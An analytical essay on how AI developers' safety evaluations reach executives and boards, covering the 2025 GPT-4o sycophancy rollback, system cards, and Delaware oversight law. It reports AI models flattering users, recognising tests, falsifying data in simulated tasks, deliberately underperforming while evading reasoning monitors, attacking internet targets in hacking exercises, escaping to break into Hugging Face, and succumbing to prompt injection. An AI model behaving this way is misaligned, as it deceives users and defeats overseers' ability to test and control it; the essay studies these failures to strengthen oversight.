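An executive may leave a test report unread simply because she has learned to expect hundreds of pages that arrive just before the launch and don't help her decide what to do, rather than to protect herself. This is the kindest explanation for leaders, and it is partly true.

### Long documents and short tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a reviewer who regularly reads these documents reports skipping parts of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, is about 210 pages long and starts with a four-page summary. Executives work from internal reports, which may be shorter, but somebody still has to condense the same results for them. A longer card isn't necessarily better. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents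 a system for collecting published test results in one format, warns that developers may treat complete paperwork as proof of good testing.

It is harder to find out how long before a release the results came in. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so the company had at most about three months to test the finished version. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caveat to its alignment results that an executive needs before approving a release: seeing no failures in the tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

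### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, choosing to rely on good evaluation scores despite its own testers' unease. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

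*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI picked the update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the reactions. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

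OpenAI released HH anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began withdrawing HH completely, which took about a day.

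The withdrawal solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

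### Did OpenAI neglect the testers' warning?

The release of HH was mainly a case of testers being overruled. By its own account, OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good results over a few testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". Neither OpenAI nor the reporters name the person who rejected the testers' warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but it is unclear whether Altman heard about the testers' doubts.

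It is also unclear what the decision-maker overruled. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised sycophancy outside that channel. In that case the decision-maker overruled a warning that the model seemed "slightly off", and the part of the finding about sycophancy was never delivered.

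The neglect came earlier, when OpenAI left sycophancy out of its release tests. Its own guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic already had a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, Altman even forwarded strange emails from users to his lieutenants and asked them to investigate. The users felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's rules made things worse because the tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether a model would help a malicious user, while the company used its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

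Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, partly defends the decision, arguing that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, that slightly odd models are common, and that stopping a launch over a vague impression feels risky. Willison (2025), by contrast, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user reactions override the judgment of the people who had tried the model.

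Willison has the better argument, because the good scores were hardly evidence against what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass its evaluations about as easily as a sincere one. The A/B test was even less reassuring, because people enjoy flattery and a flattering model would probably do especially well.

### When an alarm is probably false

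Leaders who discount an alarm are often right that it is false. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of those but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, or about 17%, are dangerous.

Whether to release a flagged model also depends on how the possible harm compares with the cost of delay. If the alarm has about a 17% chance of being true, and holding the model back costs D and would prevent a harm of H, holding is worthwhile when 0.17 × H is greater than D, or when the harm is more than about six times the cost. Suppose a delay costs $10 million. If the worst outcome is $20 million in refunds, the expected harm is about $3.5 million, and a leader can reasonably release the model. If the worst outcome is $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is about $174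 million, and she should wait even though the alarm is almost five times as likely to be false as true. So if the danger is severe harm in OpenAI's sense, the fact that an alarm is probably false may be a bad reason to launch.

Often the best response is to run a second, independent test. If it is as accurate as the first and also flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 17% to 46%. If it clears the model instead, the chance falls back to 5%. But the second test must be able to detect the same fault. If dangerous and safe models pass it equally often, even a good score leaves the chance at 17%. OpenAI's evaluations of HH were close to being tests of this kind.

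Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and that share probably grows as models become more capable. If the share were 30% instead of 5%, the same alarm would be right 63% of the time. An executive who got used to false alarms about weak models could therefore keep discounting alarms long after she should have stopped.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

In 2025, developers often published test scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they got from the scores to the conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what test result would show that they had reached that point. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its system card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results on weapons-related knowledge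 without human scores for comparison.

A low score can also result from weak testing. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests and tried harder to bring out the model's abilities, its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. A score for AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. A leader who saw only the first number would have thought the model much less capable. The internal reports may have explained this better than the published ones, but outsiders can't check.

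Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives much fuller reasons. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. One question was whether Mythos could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The company wasn't certain that the model had a dangerous ability, but it acted as if the model did and applied the safeguards.

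It was harder to tell whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It passed Anthropic's lower marker on one automated test of this ability and the only marker on another, yet Anthropic concluded that the model was not that capable. Experts who worked with it found that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. These reasons are sensible, but they make the conclusion depend heavily on expert opinion. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero, meaning it provided no useful information beyond a textbook or a simple web search. An executive who sees those ratings has to guess whether the third expert was a better judge or worse at using the model.

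OpenAI's biology scores for Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. In *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a reviewer suspects that this produced the few large increases in scores. A higher score could therefore mean that the model knows more or that it refuses more, which have nearly opposite implications for safety. The reviewer also admits to lacking the biological expertise to judge the choice of tests or where the thresholds should be, and most chief executives lack it too.

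### Testing with and without safeguards

A leader also needs to know whether a result describes what the model can do or what its safeguards will allow. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models only in a "low-refusal" version that it did not precisely define. Meta published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and did not make clear which version it meant.

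The two results together point to different decisions:

| | Model reliably refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Release it | Release may be safe, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability | Offer it only through a controlled service and protect it from theft | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). On a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that someone building a weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A leader who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated the two models alike. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and chose their cut-offs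 arbitrarily, so the study was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment.

By 2026 the practice had improved, at least at Anthropic. Its September card states which version each test used and gives some results both with and without a particular safeguard. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 read while writing code. They succeeded in 57% of attempts without a safeguard against this kind of attack, and in 13% with it. Without it, all the successful attacks came after another safeguard, meant to prevent hacking, had passed the request to an older model, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem.

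Anthropic's biology experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 whose refusal training had been removed. The company suspects that this version had somewhat more pronounced scientific weaknesses than the finished model. Those weaknesses were Anthropic's main reason for deciding that the model could not replace a specialist, and the company acknowledges that the difference modestly reduces its confidence in that conclusion.

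### Models that recognise tests

Even a clear result is hard to use if the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and the problem has grown since. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, which an executive would probably see as a 200-fold improvement. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given these suspicions and the short testing period.

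A model's written reasoning may not reveal all of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic ran an early version of Mythos 5.1 through a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user and used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. The model behaved well, but the translations suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise long before its written reasoning mentioned the possibility.

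A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing tests on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, software reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would fail on purpose without being told to. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and found no sign that its model had failed on purpose.

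Leaders can also explain away bad results by saying that the model knew it was being tested. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. The institute couldn't tell whether Astra had attacked only because it realised that the targets were fake, so an executive could treat the result as evidence of danger or dismiss it as a product of the test.

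### Who made the reports unhelpful?

Leaders share the blame for bad reports because they set the budget, the timetable and the rules for what can stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders allowed one week for testing GPT-4o in 2024. The company also gave Apollo three days, and its 2025 release process had no test for sycophancy. An executive who keeps receiving vague reports and never asks for a clearer one is partly responsible for the next. Useless reports can therefore result from leaders' neglect, even if leaders also use them to excuse it.

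But some of the problems would remain even if leaders spent generously on evaluations. Nobody has a reliable way to stop capable models from recognising tests. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. Reading the findings carefully wouldn't always have given leaders the right answer either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment to "low", after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests in ways that its internal evaluations had not caught.

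So it matters whether someone already knew how to fix the fault. OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test in 2025, as Anthropic had done three years earlier, but it had no way to get a test that Astra was certain not to recognise.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The usual proposal to make findings easier to act on is to agree on the response before anyone sees the result. With the noisy alarm above, a developer could decide that one flag delays the release by two weeks for a different kind of test, that a second flag stops it until engineers add safeguards, and that a named executive must sign off on either step. Nobody would then have to argue, three days before a launch, about what a score means.

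Such rules sometimes work, as when OpenAI's requirements for the Critical level led it to pause some of its work on Astra.

Evaluations don't give leaders something to act on when leaders can decide afterwards that the result doesn't count. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run a manipulation campaign. The model scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both reasons may be good, but Anthropic knew before the test that the people were simulated and could have decided then whether a high score would count.

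A threshold can also be too vague to bind anyone. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that they are aligned. It doesn't put a number on that limit, so its leaders could conclude that the next decline is still within it.

A developer also can't set a threshold for a fault that nobody has thought of measuring. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the user tests looked good. That promise covers faults that scores miss, but it only works if leaders are willing to disappoint users. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because it brought people back every day.

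## What do boards see, and what does the law require them to see?

A chief executive who wants more daily users may not welcome a tester's vague worry that ChatGPT has begun to flatter people. The board can overrule her because it can dismiss her, but it has to hear about the worry first. Few developers have published rules for how a finding would reach the board. Delaware, where many of them are incorporated, requires directors to try to learn about serious risks, but shareholders who sue directors for failing to do so rarely win.

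### Board oversight in twelve safety frameworks

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is still the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it never mentions the practice, 25% for a partial account with few details, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 90% for a comprehensive one. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

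OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for a board risk committee, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine developers scored 10% or less. The researchers count three developers with such a committee, but they also write that Anthropic "lacks a designated risk committee". Anthropic got 25% because its full board received reports on its models' abilities and safeguards, so only two of the twelve developers described having a board risk committee.

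A board committee can do little about risks that nobody reports to it. Naver's framework gives its board or risk committee the final decision, yet it scored only 10% for explaining how risk reports reach senior managers and directors. Amazon names the people who must be told when a model passes a danger threshold (the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers), but the list includes no directors.

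The scores measure only the frameworks, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's board sees nothing. A large public company may give AI risk to an existing board committee and describe this in documents for shareholders rather than in its framework.

The scores of the two leading developers are already out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the scored version of its framework, and it has revised the framework since. OpenAI's score of 90% is based on its April 2025 framework, which it is now rewriting. The April 2025 framework doesn't mention that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, or that the committee can stop a release that the framework's thresholds would allow.

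### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no part of the company and receive pay only for their time. They choose their successors in consultation with the company.

In practice, the trust's appointees did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board this autumn. The board has seven seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected, holds a third. The trust fills the other four, but *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), pointed out on 7 October that one had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks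 ties, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split along those lines over a safety finding. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the sale on 26 October, describes a single share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) adds that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

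The trust may see more than most boards do. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic sent the trustees each release decision before it went ahead, along with the report on safeguards and any feedback from inside or outside the company. No other developer described a comparable body outside its board. But the trustees can't block a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors, but replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to respond to one bad test result.

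They would also need help interpreting that result. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic said it wanted trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety, but none of the four made a career in AI safety.

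### What OpenAI's safety committee may do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The commitments that matter most for safety are about the SSC.

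The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. Both agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. Anthropic's directors have no such rule and must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit.

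The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and is entitled to whatever safety information its directors get. But if an executive keeps a finding from those directors, the chair won't get it either unless he asks.

He has good legal grounds for asking. The SSC can require reports from executives, and the company must lend the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could therefore request two full-time analysts with access to test records, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

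### What the committee is known to have done

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" and had many other times held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

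Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that any AI developer's directors examine safety findings, since a committee that asks for more data has at least noticed that some is missing. But he did not say which models the committee delayed or what worried it. He was also describing his own committee's work, and the public has no minutes to check his account against.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticised the restructuring, published a sceptical review in September. It called the delays encouraging but pointed out that the SSC's members are part-time directors. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired several people to give away money. When lawyers at the trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety research staff, he said the company "ensures safety" and called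 the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

OpenAI may have lent the committee staff without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee has none. But critics have been asking about staffing for a year. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the campaign's review. OpenAI could easily have answered him by saying how many people work for the committee.

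The campaign also couldn't establish what the SSC had known before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. The committee's best-known power is over releases, and most of those agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. But the agreement with California covers "model development and deployment", so the approval right might extend to a decision such as restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the right, so outsiders can't tell.

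On 9 September, days after the campaign's review, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the SSC. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback while there. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a roughly 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's practices by joining.

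The *OpenAI Report Card*, an unfriendly assessment of the restructuring's first year, treats the appointment as the bare minimum. The agreements required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's arrival met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The report card is not always careful with disputed facts. It states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

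Whatever OpenAI's motive, Christiano is unusually well qualified to read a safety evaluation. He is much more likely than a banker to ask whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. But he lacks time. If five directors each gave the committee two days a month, they would work ten days in total, about half of one full-time job. Two full-time analysts would add about 42 days a month.

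### Why directors depend on the chief executive

Directors usually meet only a few times a year. Executives draft the agenda, write the papers and choose who presents them, so a director may never learn that there was something to ask about.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell whether those processes worked. Her account fits the episode in which she found that reviewers had approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4.

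Her complaint about ChatGPT is the weakest of these. OpenAI had regarded it as a minor research preview, built on a type of model that customers could already use, and an executive might honestly have thought it too small to bring to the board. The complaint about safety processes is much more serious, because misinformed directors feel no need to investigate.

Taylor replied for OpenAI that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's 2023 dismissal and concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. That doesn't contradict Toner, because directors can dismiss a chief executive when they no longer trust what he tells them, even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous.

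Making a board more independent could make the problem worse. In a 2007 model by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice from the board but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. If he expects the directors to use what they learn against him, he may tell them less. By this reasoning, a tough committee needs its own sources of information more than a friendly one does.

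Staff who worked for the committee could provide them. They could check a summary such as "some uplift, in line with expectations" against the test records and find that the success rate had doubled. They could also talk to testers routinely, so that these conversations wouldn't look like accusations. California already requires large developers to share anonymous staff reports with directors every quarter, but those reports depend on someone deciding to complain.

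Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, took their warning about a chilling effect directly to the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but only after losing their jobs. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, so an analyst working for the committee would have had obvious reasons to talk to both of them months earlier.

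Analysts on loan from the company would be less independent, because they would presumably return to it and might not want to embarrass a future manager. A well-informed board can also act unwisely. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that the directors who dismissed Altman hurt the mission they meant to protect, because he came back and the directors who cared most about safety left. That is a fair reason for caution about giving directors more power, but a weaker argument against giving them more information, since directors who had known more in 2022 might have found a milder way to correct Altman.

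### The duty to look

Directors of a Delaware company must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, so they can't excuse themselves simply by saying that nobody told them. This duty goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments over illegal payments to doctors who sent it patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that directors have this duty.

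The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, and described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it or its warnings. Either counts as a breach only if the directors knew they weren't doing their job, which the courts call bad faith, so directors who honestly set up a mediocre system aren't liable.

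Delaware courts generally refuse to second-guess directors who inform themselves, deliberate in good faith and make a decision that turns out badly. The law therefore treats neglected findings very differently from overruled ones. Under the first part of the oversight duty, courts can hold directors liable for making no attempt to learn of a danger. This gives directors a reason to look, which a penalty only for leaders who knew of the danger would not.

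### Listeria at Blue Bell

The case that revived the duty, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made almost nothing but ice cream. The company's greatest safety risk was contamination with bacteria such as listeria, which can kill people with weak immune systems.

From 2009, government inspectors repeatedly criticised hygiene at Blue Bell's factories, and in 2013 and 2014 tests found listeria there several times. The results reached Blue Bell's managers, but the board's minutes don't mention them. The only discussion of food safety in the minutes before the crisis was in January 2014, when an executive told the directors that a recent outside audit of the company's sanitation had gone well.

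In February 2015 health officials in South Carolina found listeria in Blue Bell's products and alerted the company, and officials in Texas found it too. The directors met on 19 February, and the minutes again contain nothing about listeria. Four days later the company began a small recall. The board met again two days later, heard that more information was coming, and left the response to the managers. By late April Blue Bell had recalled everything it made. Investigators linked the outbreak to three deaths. The company shut its factories, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to raise money on terms that hurt its existing shareholders.

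One of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's records and sued the directors and two executives. Blue Bell's lawyers argued that the company followed food regulations, employed outside auditors and kept the board informed about its operations. A judge dismissed the case in 2018, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in 2019. It held that managers' efforts to comply with regulations didn't show that the directors had any system of their own for overseeing food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

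The court had to assume that Marchand's allegations were true, so it decided only that his suit could go ahead. The parties later settled for $60 million, and no court ruled that the directors had broken the law.

Blue Bell's testing had worked, but nobody reported the results to the board. The court still held that the directors might be responsible for not being told, because it was their job to set up a way for such results to reach them.

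### Boeing and McDonald's

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, managers told the directors about safety only when they chose to, and employees' internal safety complaints had no regular route to the board. After the first crash, the directors allegedly treated it mainly as a publicity problem. The judge let the case proceed on both claims, that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it ignored the warning of the first crash. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

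The 2023 *McDonald's* decision matters more for executives. Shareholders alleged that the company's former head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers as well as directors owe a duty of oversight, though an officer's duty is usually limited to their own area of responsibility. Officers must gather information about that area and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

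This rule is relevant to the two OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring. The executives who replied had made a decision to keep testing on schedule, and a court would probably not find that they made it in bad faith. But under the reasoning in *McDonald's*, it also matters whether they passed the warning to the board, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they did.

### How far the analogy holds

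Blue Bell's listeria tests mattered to the court mainly because they concerned food safety, which was mission critical for an ice cream maker. AI evaluations concern model safety, and a judge could easily call that mission critical for a company whose whole business is building powerful models. The argument would be somewhat weaker for Google or Amazon, which sell many other things.

Safety evaluation results are harder to use in court than positive listeria tests, whose meaning everyone knew. A model that scores slightly above a threshold for help with biological weapons may or may not be dangerous, and directors who accepted an honest explanation of the score would have a good defence.

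Rules also matter because Delaware judges are more willing to enforce the oversight duty when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a business risk. The best example is the case of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried malicious code, hidden by hackers, to as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. A judge dismissed their suit in 2022 because the company had given the subject to board committees, which was poor oversight but not bad faith, and because the shareholders hadn't shown that it had broken any law on cybersecurity. Until recently an AI developer could have made the same defence. California's new law on safety frameworks weakens that defence, because a developer can now break the law by failing to follow its own framework.

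OpenAI would be hard to sue successfully under the first part of the duty. It has a committee, a reporting process and sworn testimony that the committee delayed releases, so nobody could say that its board utterly failed to create a system. The message board that a team noticed in May shows that the system missed something, but after *SolarWinds* a gap like that probably isn't enough. A shareholder would have a stronger case by proving that directors received a clear warning and did nothing. A developer whose board never discussed safety evaluations would be more exposed.

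### Who could sue, and whether anyone has

Anthropic, both parts of OpenAI, Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are Delaware companies. Microsoft is a Washington company, Musk set up xAI in Nevada, and Naver, Cohere and G42 are foreign, so Delaware's courts wouldn't apply the duty to their boards in the same way.

Oversight suits are hard to win even in Delaware. Allen called the theory behind them possibly the hardest in corporate law to win with. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must first convince a judge that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members. Before they can question any witnesses, they need detailed facts about what directors knew. In 2025 Delaware also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The change would matter less in a case like Marchand's,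 which relied on what the minutes left out, than in one that relied on an executive's emails.

Any money recovered goes to the company, to cover its own losses. If a model harmed a million strangers but didn't hurt its developer's profits, there might be nothing to recover. The duty therefore does least to address slow, scattered harms, which leaders are already most tempted not to look for.

No shareholder appears to have brought such a claim over an AI developer's safety evaluations. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI rested on OpenAI's charitable mission. The nearest precedent at a developer is a privacy case, in which Meta's shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee how the company handled users' data. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. So far, the shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly been employees, investment funds and business partners,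 few of whom would want to sue. Anthropic's public offering would change this. People who bought its shares would have almost no say in who sits on the board, but they could ordinarily ask a court to hold the directors to their duty.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are better placed than any shareholder to question OpenAI's board, and neither would first have to prove that the company had lost money. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are officially all of humanity. California's can take disputes over the 2025 agreement to court in San Francisco, and his office is already investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. They could ask the SSC what it knew in June and July, and whether it has any staff.

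## Would disclosure duties make leaders look?

An attorney general usually questions a company's directors only after something has gone wrong. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that require developers to disclose what their safety evaluations found, without being asked. The rules are meant to inform governments and the public, but they could also change what a company's own leaders read.

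Someone senior normally has to approve a document that could expose the company to a fine, which gives that person a reason to read it first. In the invented case of the model that doubled people's success at rescuing a laboratory culture, a chief executive who had to approve a public statement of that result would almost certainly have seen it. Publication also lets journalists and regulators ask what the company did about the doubled rate, and a leader who expects that question will want to have an answer ready.

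Neither effect is certain. The chief executive may leave the approval to a lawyer who checks the wording but not the biology, and outsiders can only ask about what the company chose to write down.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law, which is that companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. The fullest duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

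The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. The report has to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card that covers all this meets the requirement.

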